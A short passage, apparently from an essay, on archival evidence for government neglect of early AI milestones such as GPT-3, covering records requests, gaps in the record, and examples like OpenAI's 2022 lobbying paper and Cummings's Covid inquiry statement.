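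The older American papers may matter more for explaining the neglect itself, and people can already request them. If the subcommittee that was supposed to watch for milestones reported GPT-3 to senior officials in 2020 and the officials ignored it, they either weren't paying attention or didn't believe the report. If nobody was still writing reports, the government had stopped looking. Requests can take years to process, so it would help to start early.

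Even complete archives will leave gaps, because people seldom write down that they kept quiet to avoid ridicule, and companies have no duty to open their files. But some of the evidence could come out sooner. Reporters obtained OpenAI's 2022 lobbying paper from the European Commission within a year. The Covid inquiry published Cummings's statement about 2020 only three years after the events, though governments usually order such inquiries after a disaster.
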